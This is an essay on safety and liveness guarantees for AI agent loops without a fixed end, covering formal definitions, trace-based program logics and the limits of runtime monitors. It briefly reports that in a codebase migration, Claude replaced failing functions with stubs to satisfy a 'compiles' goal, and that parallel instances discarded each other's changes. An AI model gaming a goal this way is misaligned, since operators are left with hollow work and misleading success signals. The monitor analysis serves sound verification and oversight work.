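# Safety and liveness guarantees for AI agent loops that run without a fixed end

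## Agent loops and the two kinds of guarantee

An AI agent is usually a language model that ordinary code calls repeatedly. The code sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes (such as a shell command, a database query or an email), adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop. Some agent loops end when a task is finished, such as fixing a bug. Others have no natural end because work keeps arriving. For example, a loop that answers customers or monitors a server should run for as long as the service exists.

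Operators want two kinds of guarantee from an agent loop that has no fixed end. A safety guarantee rules something out at every moment of the run, such as deleting a customer's records without permission. A liveness guarantee is a promise that something will eventually happen, such as every customer getting an answer. Both terms are decades old and come from the theory of concurrent programs. "Safety" in that theory differs from "AI safety" because it covers any prohibition, even a trivial one, but excludes the harm that comes from never acting. The two kinds of guarantee need different proofs. Agents add a further difficulty because the event that stops the loop often depends on a learned component whose behaviour nobody can determine by reading its code.

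Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that a language model becomes an agent only once surrounding software supplies tools to act with and memory that lasts across calls. This software is called a scaffold or a harness, terms that *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats as synonyms. Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight components, and three of them bear directly on guarantees: orchestration, which includes the rule for stopping; the permission model, which determines whether an action is automatic, needs approval or is forbidden; and the execution runtime, with its timeouts and retries. An update to the scaffold can change how the loop terminates even when the model stays the same, so a guarantee applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold, unless the proof works for every model.

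In the most common design, the model's output ends the loop. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the loop repeats until the model produces a response that requests no tools (*How the agent loop works*). Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but neither is capped by default. The benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses a loop that ends the same way. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the code around its coding agent as "purely mechanical". If the model requests tools, the code runs them and calls the model again.

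Loops like this now run for days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how the JavaScript runtime Bun, 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, was moved to Rust. About 50 workflows ran continuously over 11 days in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each workflow was a loop that took a task from a list, did it, had other instances of the model review the result, applied their comments and took the next task. In one case, 64 instances of Claude worked in parallel through a list of about 16,000 compiler errors. About two minutes into the main translation run, instances that shared one copy of the code began to issue Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's changes. Sumner had the workflow's instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. For memory and processor use, Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system impose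 the limits. Gertler and colleagues make the same distinction between an instruction, which is context that the model sees, and a mandatory check, which has to be outside the model's discretion.

### A ticket agent and its four requirements

Sumner's task lists eventually ran out. A support desk's list does not, which makes it a better example of a loop without a fixed end. Suppose an agent works through a queue of support tickets, oldest first, with this scaffold:

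```
while true:                             # outer loop
    ticket = queue.take_oldest()        # waits if the queue is empty
    history = [instructions, ticket]
    while ticket.state == "open":       # inner loop
        wait_until_affordable()         # sleeps past midnight if need be
        action = model(history)
        if permitted(action):           # looks up approvals for deletions
            result = execute(action)    # may close or hand over the ticket
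        else:
            result = "refused"
        history = history + [action, result]
```

A ticket counts as accepted from the moment it enters the queue. The function `wait_until_affordable` lets a pass begin only if the day's remaining allowance covers the most that one pass can cost. The operator has four requirements:

1. *Approval*: the agent deletes nothing before a person has approved that deletion.
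2. *Spending*: the total for any one day stays under a limit.
3. *Service*: every accepted ticket eventually closes or passes to a person.
4. *Continuity*: the outer loop never halts.

All four concern the trace, the sequence of states or events that one run produces. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, records a trace as a list of calls with their arguments and results, and states its rules as logical formulas over that list. One of its rules requires that before any call cancels a reservation, an earlier call has looked up the same reservation. The approval requirement has the same form because every deletion of a record must come after an approval for that record.

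Soteria's traces are finite because each belongs to one task, but the ticket agent needs infinite ones. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, handle both by treating a run that stops as if it repeated its last state forever, so that every run is infinite.

### From stopping correctly to running correctly

The first methods for proving programs correct assumed that programs stop. Robert Floyd's 1967 paper dealt with two claims, partial correctness and termination. Partial correctness means that if the program starts with its precondition true and stops, its final state satisfies the postcondition. Termination means that the program stops. Total correctness means both.

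The inner loop of the ticket agent guarantees partial correctness but not termination. The loop exits only when the ticket is no longer open, so if it exits, the ticket has closed or gone to a person. This holds for any model, even one that outputs noise. But nothing in the code prevents the model from proposing the same unapproved deletion on every pass and being refused each time, forever. Anthropic says that after a rejection the model "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed, but an observation about what a model typically does cannot prove that the loop terminates.

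A loop can be totally correct and still produce the wrong result if its postcondition is wrong. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's packages to compile, Claude replaced the functions that had errors with stubs. The loop could then finish with its postcondition literally true, but it was the wrong postcondition. GitHub keeps two separate signals for a similar reason. One always appears when the loop has ended, and the other appears only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete, which it may do mistakenly.

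Programs that consist of several processes running side by side, such as operating systems, mostly have no final state to which a postcondition could apply. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) gives this as the reason for introducing safety and liveness. Few such algorithms were supposed to terminate, so Floyd's two claims, partial correctness and termination, needed a generalisation. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) had given it informally. A safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property states that "something must happen". Partial correctness is a safety property, since it means that the program will not stop with a wrong result, and termination is a liveness property. The two concepts fit open-ended agents well because they were developed for programs that were mostly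 not meant to end.

Lamport's first example resembles the ticket queue. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, another takes messages out, and both repeat forever. The number n of messages in the buffer always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The proof uses a condition that implies this bound. The condition is true at the start, and no single step of either process can make it false, so the proof holds however long the program runs. Lamport calls such a condition an invariant if it is true throughout the execution. For a single loop, it is enough to check one point, so a loop invariant is a statement that is true each time the loop is about to repeat. "Today's spending is within the limit" is an invariant of the inner loop above, since each pass begins only if the allowance covers it.

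A liveness guarantee needs a variant, which is a quantity that falls on each pass and cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never drops below zero. The inner loop as written has no variant, because the history only grows and nothing shrinks. A counter of remaining turns, with a forced handover to a person at zero, would supply one, provided that every model call and tool call returns.

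Lamport also noted that the producer and consumer proof holds even under absurd schedules in which the computer only ever runs one of the two processes, because such a schedule cannot make a safety property false. But a liveness proof has to assume that these schedules don't occur.

### The definitions of Alpern and Schneider

The informal split leaves room for dispute, since almost any requirement can take either a positive or a negative wording. Lamport made safety precise in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Let S be the set of possible states, `S*` the finite sequences of states and `S^ω` the infinite ones. A property P is a set of infinite sequences, namely the runs that comply with it. Write σ[..i] for the first i states of σ. Then:

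```
P is a safety property if
    for every σ in S^ω:  if σ is not in P, then
        there is an i ≥ 0 such that for every β in S^ω:  σ[..i]β is not in P

P is a liveness property if
    for every α in S*  there is a β in S^ω such that  αβ is in P
```

A run that violates a safety property does so by some identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the violation. Katoen (2019), in the lecture notes *Safety and Liveness Properties*, calls the run up to that point a bad prefix. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property, so only an infinite run can violate it. The continuation β may be any sequence of states, including one that the program could never produce. The definitions therefore classify requirements without determining whether a given program meets them.

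Many requirements are neither purely safety properties nor purely liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof starts with the set C of runs whose prefixes each have some continuation in P. Every run in P belongs to C.

- C is a safety property. A run outside C has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every other run with that prefix is outside C too.
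- Let L consist of P together with all runs outside C. The intersection of C and L is then exactly P.
- L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning α. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, then all its continuations lie outside C, and so they are in L as well.

Total correctness is a good test of the construction. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) uses a predicate Done that holds in a state if and only if the program has terminated. Let P contain the runs that either start with the precondition false or reach Done with the postcondition true. The only runs in C but not in P are those that start with the precondition true and never reach Done, because at every finite point such a run could still terminate with the postcondition true. C excludes any run that has stopped with a wrong result, since no continuation can correct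 it, so C is partial correctness. L excludes exactly the endless runs with a true precondition, so L is termination.

By itself, the theorem is weaker than it looks, because Alpern and Schneider also showed that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties when there are at least two states. The split into safety and liveness is useful because it matches methods of proof. The 1986 paper represents properties as automata that read infinite runs, and derives what a proof must establish for each. Proving a safety property requires invariants but never a variant, while proving a liveness property requires a variant and, in general, invariants too.

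The theorem also covers only properties of single runs. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) gives the example of a phone that its owner should always be able to switch off, even if the owner never does. No single run can show whether that is true, because it depends on runs that did not take place. "An operator can always shut the agent down" is this kind of requirement, as is any claim that an agent succeeds with a certain probability.

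### Classifying the four requirements

| Requirement | Class | What a violation looks like | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | safety | a deletion with no earlier approval | an invariant about the record of approvals |
| Spending | safety | a moment when the day's total breaks the limit | an invariant about the day's total |
| Service | liveness | an infinite run in which some ticket stays open | a variant, with supporting invariants |
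| Continuity | safety, if halting is visible | a halted state | the invariant "not halted" |

The approval requirement is a safety property but not an invariant, because it depends on what happened earlier. Katoen discusses a similar rule, that a cash machine may pay out only after someone has entered a correct PIN. A single state of the machine is not enough to determine whether the rule holds. Lamport's solution is to add variables, since any safety property becomes an invariant when the state includes enough history. The ticket agent's scaffold therefore has to keep a log of approvals and deletions outside the model's prompt. The invariant is then that every deleted record appears among the approved ones.

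Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) define 30 properties for multi-agent systems in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, and some closely resemble these four. Their introductory safety example forbids an agent to execute an investment before another agent has calculated the risk. Their liveness example is that a user who submits a request eventually receives a final response. They don't always label properties as Alpern and Schneider would. For example, they classify as fairness the rule that every call to another agent eventually receives a response, but by the 1985 definition this is a liveness property, like the service requirement.

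The service requirement is a liveness property because any finite run that leaves a ticket open, however long, could continue with the ticket closing. The endless sequence of refused deletions violates the requirement, but no finite part of that sequence does. Proving the requirement for the ticket agent requires showing that the inner loop ends for every ticket. Each pass of the outer loop then reduces the number of tickets ahead of any waiting ticket by one, so that number is a variant and every ticket gets its turn. If the inner loop never ends on one ticket, all the tickets behind it are blocked.

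Liveness is still a weak guarantee. Suppose 100 tickets arrive each day and the daily allowance covers 80. The backlog grows by 20 a day, and a ticket that arrives after a year waits about three months. Every ticket still closes eventually, so the service requirement holds. A customer would rather have an answer within a day, but a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because missing it is a visible event. Katoen quotes Lamport conceding that liveness is "always an approximation to the property we really care about". Lamport argued that a proof with real deadlines needs distracting assumptions about timing, while the weaker proof at least shows the absence of infinite loops. That is useful for agents, because the code above permits an endless inner loop.

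### What "always finishes" means for a loop without an end

The continuity requirement is a safety property if the trace records halting, as with the predicate Done, even though a requirement to run forever looks like liveness. A run violates it when Done becomes true, and nothing afterwards can undo that. Without Done, the trace of a stopped run shows only a state that has stopped changing, because by convention the run repeats its last state. A program that is merely waiting produces the same finite trace. The requirement then becomes "the state keeps changing", which is a liveness property because it has no bad prefix.

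An agent can keep running without answering any tickets. While the inner loop is stuck on one ticket, the outer loop has not halted, so the continuity requirement still holds. An outer loop with an empty body would also satisfy it, along with the approval and spending requirements. Katoen remarks that doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property, and here the agent can be busy the whole time and still get nothing done. "Keeps answering" is the liveness property that an operator has in mind, and it applies to tickets. For an open-ended agent, "always finishes" has to mean that each piece of work finishes, because the whole program finishing would be a breakdown.

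The inner loop should therefore terminate and the outer loop should not, so a limit that suits one can be wrong for the other. For example, a fixed budget for the agent's whole lifetime would force the outer loop to terminate, which the continuity requirement forbids. If every ticket costs at least one cent and the budget is 10,000 dollars, the agent can handle at most a million tickets. The remaining budget is a variant of the outer loop, because it falls by at least a cent on each pass and cannot fall below zero. Letting the program idle once the money ran out would preserve continuity in name only, and any ticket still in the queue would stay open forever, violating the service requirement. The daily limit does not force termination, because the allowance rises again each midnight and so is not a variant. A cap on the spending for a single ticket is also harmless if the scaffold reserves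 enough money to pass the ticket to a person when the cap is reached.

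## Program logics for loops that may run forever

A program logic is a set of rules for proving claims about a program from its code. These claims are usually Hoare triples, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. In the triple {U} s {Z}, s is a program, U is a condition on its starting state, and Z is a condition on its final state. A triple can be read as a claim of either partial or total correctness. Silver and Zdancewic (2021) write in *Dijkstra Monads Forever* that total correctness implies termination, while partial correctness assumes it.

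Each reading has its own rule for while-loops, with the premise above the line and the conclusion below it. The guard e is the condition the loop tests before each pass. The letter I is an invariant, and t is a variant whose values are non-negative whole numbers.

```
Partial correctness:
    {e and I}  s  {I}
    ----------------------------------
    {I}  while e do s  {I and not e}

Total correctness:
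    for every n:  {e and I and t = n}  s  {I and t < n}
    ------------------------------------------------------
    {I and t = m}  while e do s  {I and t ≤ m and not e}
```

A loop that should never stop has the guard "true", and neither rule is useful for it. The partial-correctness rule gives the postcondition "I and not true", which no state satisfies. This is accurate, because the loop has no final state, but a false condition implies every other condition. A loop that deletes records forever therefore satisfies the triple whose postcondition is "every record still exists". The total-correctness rule proves nothing about the loop unless the precondition is contradictory, because its variant is a whole number that would have to fall on every pass, and a whole number cannot keep falling forever.

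The premise of the partial-correctness rule implies that the invariant I is true whenever a pass begins, even in an endless run. The conclusion omits this because a triple describes only the states before and after a run.

### Postconditions on whole traces

Nakata and Uustalu (2015), in *A Hoare Logic for the Coinductive Trace-Based Big-Step Semantics of While*, keep the triple but change its last part. In their logic, which they first published in 2010, {U} s {P} means that running s from a state satisfying U produces a trace satisfying P. The programs belong to While, a textbook language with integer variables, assignments, a statement "skip" that does nothing, sequencing, if-statements and while-loops. Two rules define its traces:

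```
⟨σ⟩ is a trace                        (one state, which is the last)
σ :: τ is a trace if τ is a trace     (σ comes first, then τ)
```

Under the usual inductive reading, a trace is built by applying these rules finitely many times, so every trace is finite. Nakata and Uustalu read the rules coinductively, which also allows a trace built by applying the second rule forever without ever reaching the first. Such a trace has a first state and always a next one, but no last one. Nakata and Uustalu define "finite" inductively and "infinite" coinductively, instead of defining one as the negation of the other.

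If infinite traces are included, every While program produces exactly one trace from each starting state. A triple then needs no condition about termination, because there is always a trace on which to evaluate P.

Each assignment adds a state to the trace, and so does each test of a guard, which repeats the current state. The whole construction depends on the states added by tests. Suppose that tests took no time, and consider the claim that "while true do skip", started in σ, produces some trace τ. The rule for loops would then require that one pass of "skip" leaves the state at σ, which it does, and that the loop, started again in σ, produces τ, which is the original claim. A coinductive definition accepts infinitely deep justifications, so it would accept this circular one for any τ. Nakata and Uustalu point out that the endless loop would then count as equivalent to a program that stops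 at once, and that in "while true do skip; x := 17" the assignment could take place after the endless loop. If each test adds a state, every pass through the loop adds another σ to the trace, so the only trace that fits is σ repeated forever. Uustalu (2013), in *Coinductive big-step semantics and Hoare logics for nontermination*, gives the minimum requirement, which is that testing a guard that turns out to be true must take a unit of time.

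Agent logs can cause a similar confusion. If the ticket agent's scaffold logs only the actions it executes, a run in which it refuses every proposal looks the same as one in which the agent has halted, because the log stops growing in both. Logging every model call, even when the scaffold refuses the proposal, distinguishes the two cases, as the repeated state does.

### The while rule for traces

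Conditions on traces need their own vocabulary, and Nakata and Uustalu keep it small:

| Notation | Traces that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| ⟨U⟩ | a single state, which satisfies U |
| ⟨U⟩² | the same state twice, satisfying U, as when the program tests a guard |
| P ** Q, or "chop" | a part satisfying P followed by a part satisfying Q, with one shared state where they meet |
| P†, or iteration | traces satisfying P joined end to end, possibly infinitely many of them |
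| finite, infinite | traces with a last state, traces without one |

If the part of a trace satisfying P never ends, the whole trace satisfies the chop P ** Q, whatever Q is. This matches how programs behave, since in "s0; s1" the second statement never runs if the first never stops. Chop is defined by following the P part state by state and checking Q only if that part ends, because no general method can decide beforehand whether it is finite. "Runs forever" can then be written as true ** ⟨false⟩. No state satisfies "false", so a trace can satisfy this formula only by never reaching the state that would have to satisfy it.

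The rule for loops is then:

```
U implies I          {e and I}  s  {P ** ⟨I⟩}
--------------------------------------------------------
{U}  while e do s  {⟨U⟩² ** (P ** ⟨I⟩²)† ** ⟨not e⟩}
```

The premise is that each pass produces a trace satisfying P and, if the pass ends, leaves I true. The conclusion describes the run as a first test of the guard, then any number of passes with a new test after each, and finally a state in which the guard is false. If the guard is "true", the last part becomes ⟨false⟩, and the postcondition means that the run is infinite and consists of passes that each satisfy P. The same false condition made the old rule useless for such loops, but here it shows that the run never ends.

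A loop can run forever by completing infinitely many passes or by entering one pass that never ends. Silver and Zdancewic call these external and internal divergence, respectively. In an agent loop, a model that never closes its ticket causes external divergence, and a tool call that never returns causes internal divergence.

The older readings of a triple, partial and total correctness, are special cases. Partial correctness with postcondition Z becomes true ** ⟨Z⟩, which allows any trace but requires Z of the last state if there is one. Total correctness becomes finite ** ⟨Z⟩. Nakata and Uustalu show how to convert proofs in the two older logics into proofs in theirs step by step, without inventing new invariants or variants. Converting in the other direction loses whatever the trace condition P required of the intermediate states. Converting to a total-correctness proof also requires a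 bound on the length of every trace that satisfies P from the given starting state, and this bound is used as the variant.

They prove the logic sound, meaning that every triple it derives is true of every run, and complete, meaning that it can derive every true triple. They checked both proofs in Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Completeness is of limited help in practice. The logic lets a proof weaken a postcondition by any true implication, even one that a given system of axioms cannot prove, and no fixed system of axioms can prove all the truths of arithmetic. The rules for programs will therefore never block a proof, but somebody still has to find the invariants and establish the implications.

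### A search with no number of steps

Nakata and Uustalu work in constructive logic, which accepts "there is a number with this property" only together with a way to find the number. Uustalu gives a practical reason for the restriction: a constructive proof can be turned into a program. It also separates two claims that classical logic treats as one, that a run is finite and that it is not infinite. Their first example shows the gap:

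```
x := 0
while not B(x) do x := x + 1
```

B is any property of whole numbers that a program can test, and the only assumption is that B is not false of every number. In classical logic, it follows that some number satisfies B. The search starts at zero and cannot step past the first such number, k, so it terminates, with k − x as a variant. In constructive logic the first step of this argument fails, because the assumption does not supply a k, and without k there is no variant.

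The missing step is Markov's principle, which states that if a testable property is not false of every number, then it is true of some number. The principle is provable in classical logic but not in constructive logic. Arguing that we can find the number by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on is circular, because that search is the program in question and the argument assumes that it stops.

Nakata and Uustalu can prove that the search does not run forever. They use the trivial invariant "true", and the while rule then gives a trace in which x starts at zero and rises by one for as long as B fails. They call this condition cofinally(0). A trace satisfies cofinally(n) if x is n at its start and either B(n) holds and the trace ends with the test of the guard, or B(n) fails and the trace continues with one satisfying cofinally(n + 1). If such a trace ends, its last state satisfies B(x), because the trace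 can end only when B holds.

Now suppose that an infinite trace satisfied cofinally(0). It would not end at x = 0, so B(0) would be false, and the remainder would be an infinite trace satisfying cofinally(1). By induction, B would be false of every number, which contradicts the assumption. The derived triple is therefore

```
{true}  Search  {(true ** ⟨B(x)⟩) and not infinite}
```

finite ** ⟨B(x)⟩ cannot be proved constructively, because the argument shows that an infinite run is impossible but does not give a number of steps.

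### A counter that reaches every number

The second example has no intended end:

```
x := 0
while true do x := x + 1
```

Partial and total correctness are not useful here, for the reasons above. In the trace logic, Nakata and Uustalu prove a liveness property of this program, which never stops. For every n, the run satisfies finite ** ⟨x = n⟩ ** true, meaning that x equals n after finitely many steps and anything may follow.

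The invariant is again "true". The while rule describes a trace that starts with x at zero and continues with passes that each raise x by one. This description finishes with ⟨false⟩, which no state can satisfy, so the trace never ends. We must still show that the trace reaches n. Every pass adds exactly two states, one for the assignment and one for the next test of the guard. Setting x to zero takes one step, so x equals n after at most 2n + 1 steps, which we can prove by induction on n. Nakata and Uustalu suggest imagining that each assignment to x makes a system call with the new value. The same technique would then prove that a program that runs forever eventually makes each of those calls.

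A third example comes closer to the structure of an agent:

```
while true do
    y := x
    while y ≠ 0 do y := y − 1
    x := x + 1
```

If x starts at zero, it takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but stays the same between increments while the inner loop counts down. These pauses grow without limit, but each one ends, which can be proved with y as the inner loop's variant. When Nakata and Uustalu compare this run with the plain sequence of numbers, they ignore any finite stretch in which x does not change, but never an infinite one. If they ignored infinite stretches too, a program that loops forever before printing "hello" would count as equivalent to one that just prints it. Similarly, the ticket agent's outer loop makes progress only if every run of its inner loop ends.

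### Why nondivergence is not a safety property

Nondivergence is a liveness property, although a proof that something does not happen sounds like a safety proof. No finite beginning of a run of the search shows that the run will be infinite, because the next test might succeed. By the definition of Alpern and Schneider, both "the run is finite" and "the run is not infinite" are liveness properties, and in classical logic they are the same property. The safety part of the result about the search is true ** ⟨B(x)⟩, which forbids stopping at a wrong number.

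A proof that a loop terminates yields a number of steps, whereas a proof that it does not diverge need not. This difference matters to anyone who has to set a timeout. Let B(k) mean that the model's k-th action closes the ticket or passes it to a person. If every call returns, the ticket agent's inner loop is a search for the first k for which B(k) holds. The assumption "The model will not refuse to stop forever" means that B is not false of every number. This implies that the inner loop does not diverge, but it does not establish how many turns the loop will take. An operator whose ticket is still open after 200 turns cannot use the assumption to tell whether the loop will stop at turn 201 or at turn two million.

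Classical logic does not help the operator either. Silver and Zdancewic use it in their framework because they need the lemma that every computation either diverges or returns a value, and a constructive proof of that lemma would amount to a program that solves the halting problem. The lemma lets them conclude that the inner loop terminates from a proof that it does not diverge, which constructive logic does not allow in general. But the classical proof shows that some k exists without giving its value, so the operator still cannot use it to set a timeout.

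Even a full proof of termination need not give one limit that fits every run. Li, Zilberstein and Silva (2024), in *Total Outcome Logic*, discuss a program that sets x to an arbitrary whole number and then counts down to zero. Every run ends, but no number of steps is enough for all runs. They write that variants are not enough to prove termination here. That is a point about their own semantics, which builds the meaning of a loop from finite approximations, each of which still contains an unfinished run. A proof that takes each starting value separately can use x as the variant. Whole-number variants do fail, however, if the arbitrary choice happens inside the loop:

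```
x := −1
while x ≠ 0 do
    if x < 0 then x := any whole number ≥ 0
    else x := x − 1
```

This loop also always ends. But from x = n it still needs n passes, so a variant must be at least n there. Its value at x = −1 would then have to exceed its value at every n, and no whole number is that large. A model that writes itself a to-do list on its first turn and then works through it behaves like this program. The list is finite, but nobody can bound the number of turns until the model has written it. A cap on the list's length would restore an ordinary variant.

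### Proofs for the ticket agent

The language While is deterministic, but an agent's code does not determine the language model's output. Nakata and Uustalu say their logic "can be adjusted to deal with exceptions and nondeterminism", but they do not make the adjustment. The ticket agent can be handled without it. Let a(0), a(1), a(2), ... be an arbitrary sequence of actions, and replace the k-th call to the model with a lookup of a(k). The program is then deterministic for any fixed sequence. A model's outputs during a run always form some such sequence, so a proof that assumes nothing about the sequence covers every model. Tool results, new tickets and approvals can be supplied by further sequences in the same way.

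Let J be the condition that every deleted record appears in the log of approvals, and let always(J) describe the traces in which every state satisfies J. The approval requirement needs this stronger condition, because a loop invariant covers only the moments at which a pass begins. The proof starts with a single pass of the inner loop, for which it has to establish

```
{ticket open and J}  one pass  {always(J) ** ⟨J⟩}
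```

Waiting for the budget and looking up the next action delete nothing, so J still holds after both. If the action is a deletion, the scaffold executes it only after finding that record in the log, so J still holds afterwards. If the record is not in the log, the scaffold refuses the deletion and the records stay unchanged. Any other action preserves J as long as it deletes nothing.

That last condition is the weak point of the proof. It holds if the agent's only tools are "reply to customer", "look up order" and "delete record", but not if the agent also has a shell, because a shell command can delete records without the scaffold recognising the deletion. The proof also relies on the log keeping every approval. If people can withdraw approvals, someone may withdraw one between the lookup and the deletion. J would still be true if the log only grows, but it would no longer express what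 the operator wanted.

Given this premise, the while rule gives a postcondition for the inner loop that implies always(J). Applying the rule again, with the inner loop as part of the body, gives always(J) for the outer loop. The proof does not depend on whether the inner loop stops. If it never stops, chop places no condition on what would have come next, and J has held throughout. The spending requirement can be proved in the same way, with "today's total is within the limit" in place of J, if the scaffold charges each pass to the day on which it begins.

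The outer loop's guard is "true", so its postcondition also ends in ⟨false⟩ and the run is infinite, which is the continuity requirement. The rule establishes this with no extra work because While programs cannot crash. Since a real scaffold can crash, a proof about one would need the extension to exceptions that Nakata and Uustalu mention.

The service requirement is where the proof breaks down. It needs finite ** ⟨ticket not open⟩ as a postcondition of the inner loop. If every a(k) is the same unapproved deletion, the run is infinite, so the triple is false. Since the logic is sound, no cleverness in choosing a variant will derive it. A turn counter changes the program so that the triple becomes true:

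```
turns = 50
while ticket.state == "open":
    if turns == 0:
        hand_over(ticket)          # no model call
    else:
        turns = turns - 1
        ...                        # the old loop body
```

The variant is turns + 1 while the ticket is open and 0 otherwise. It starts at 51. Each pass with turns left lowers it by at least one, and a pass with none left hands the ticket over, which lowers it from 1 to 0. The inner loop therefore ends within 51 passes for every sequence of actions, including noise.

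The premise of the total-correctness rule also requires each pass to end, which depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. Model calls and tool calls must return, and they do if the scaffold puts a time limit on each. The wait for the budget must end, and it does if a full day's allowance covers at least one pass. The handover must succeed, and the old loop body must not reset the counter.

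For every accepted ticket i, the outer loop can now satisfy finite ** ⟨ticket i not open⟩ ** true, which has the same form as the result about the counter. The proof is by induction on the number of tickets ahead of i. The body of the outer loop does not always terminate, because take_oldest may wait forever once the queue is empty. The proof still holds, because the queue is not empty while ticket i is in it.

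This proof gives an upper bound on the wait, which the assumption that the model will eventually stop does not. A ticket with 19 others ahead of it, counting the one in progress, waits for at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 model calls. That is about ten days if the daily allowance covers 100 calls, or nearly three years if it covers only one. Because the bound is fixed in advance, "handed over within 51 passes" is a safety property, like any other deadline.

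### Later logics

Two more recent logics suit the inner loop but not the outer one. *Total Outcome Logic*, by Li and colleagues, treats nontermination as a possible outcome of a program, alongside its final states, and gives each outcome a weight. Depending on the weights, the program's choices may be nondeterministic or probabilistic. In the probabilistic case, a loop may stop with probability 1 even if there is no bound on its length. The logic can be used to prove that a program always terminates or that it sometimes does not. For the inner loop without a counter, a proof of nontermination would establish the bug rather than merely fail to rule it out. But the logic groups all infinite runs under one outcome, so it cannot distinguish a support agent that answers tickets forever from one that is stuck.

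*An Expressive Trace Logic for Recursive Programs* (Gurov and Hähnle, 2024) extends conditions on traces to programs with recursive procedures, again using chop as a connective. The logic can express that a call happened exactly once or that calls came in a certain order, which would suit rules about the order of tool calls. It covers only terminating executions, and the paper describes extending it to infinite runs as future work that is "not trivial".

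For the outer loop, a logic has to combine infinite runs with an environment that gives answers the program cannot predict. Silver and Zdancewic represent programs as interaction trees. A tree has a node for each question the program puts to its environment and a branch for each possible answer, and it may be infinitely deep. One of their examples is very nearly an agent loop:

```
while query() do skip
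```

The loop continues as long as the environment answers "true" to query(). Silver and Zdancewic prove that it either runs forever, with every answer "true", or halts after finitely many "true" answers followed by one "false". If "true" stands for a model response that requests a tool and "false" for one that does not, this is the exit condition of the most common agent design. The specification establishes that any infinite run comes from the environment's answers and not from the code itself, but it does not guarantee that the loop stops. Their framework also accepts "diverges" as a postcondition, which suits operating systems and other programs that should not stop.

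*Structural Temporal Logic for Mechanized Program Verification* (2024) presents Ticl, a logic that handles nondeterminism, nontermination and interaction together. Its specifications can describe both finite and infinite runs.

Silver and Zdancewic's framework lacked a direct way to write "always" and "eventually". Yang, Yin and Chen (2026), in *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees*, add these operators to it and verify the result in Rocq (formerly Coq). The operators alone cannot easily express requirements that depend on what has happened so far, such as "every block of memory that the program allocates is eventually freed, and the program never touches it again". Yang and colleagues express these with a generator, a function that takes each event as it occurs and returns a requirement on the rest of the run. Allocating a block generates "eventually free this block",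 and freeing it generates "never read, write or free it again".

The service requirement fits this scheme well, since each accepted ticket would generate the obligation "eventually close this ticket or hand it over". In this framework, a program satisfies a specification only if all its traces do, whatever answers the environment gives. If the model is part of the environment, its answers could repeat a refused deletion forever. The ticket agent without a turn counter therefore fails the specification, even if no actual model would behave that way.

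## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

Nobody can prove in advance what a language model will propose, but a program called a runtime monitor can check each proposed action before it takes effect. The monitor may block or change actions, or add others. The function `permitted` in the ticket agent is a small monitor. It works whatever the model outputs, so an operator might hope to enforce all four requirements this way. Results from computer security, most of them older than language-model agents, show that what a monitor can enforce depends on what it may do about a bad action and which events it can prevent.

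### Monitors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when its next step would violate a policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels are examples. By definition, such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or could have done instead.

Let ok(σ) mean that the policy accepts the run σ. Runs may be finite or infinite, and a finite run is one in which the program stops. Any policy that a halting monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

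```
(1) a program complies if and only if ok(σ) for every run σ it can produce
(2) if not ok(τ) for a finite run τ, then not ok(τσ) for every continuation σ
(3) if not ok(σ), then not ok(σ[..i]) for some i
```

Condition 1 holds because the monitor observes a single run and cannot compare it with others. Condition 2 holds because the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot allow τ if it is unacceptable as a complete run, even when a later step might repair it. Condition 3 holds because the monitor has to intervene after finitely many steps or not at all.

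If the policy rejects a run, then by condition 3 it also rejects some finite prefix of that run, and by condition 2 it rejects every continuation of that prefix. This is the definition of a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt can enforce only safety properties.

The service requirement does not meet the conditions. If the policy rejected a finite run in which a ticket is still open, condition 2 would make it reject every continuation, including those in which the ticket closes. The policy must therefore accept all such runs. But then condition 3 fails for the endless run of refused deletions, which the policy should reject even though it accepts every finite part of it. Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot guarantee the service, because the seller may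 stop.

The approval requirement meets all three conditions. Schneider describes monitors as automata that block any step for which they have no transition. For the ticket agent, the automaton's state is the set of records whose deletion a person has approved, and the automaton has a transition for deleting a record only if that record is in the set.

Halting the ticket agent when it attempts a bad deletion would violate the continuity requirement, so its scaffold blocks the deletion and lets the agent continue. Schneider also considers this option, and finds that a monitor that can either halt the program or notify it enforces the same class of policies as one that can only halt it.

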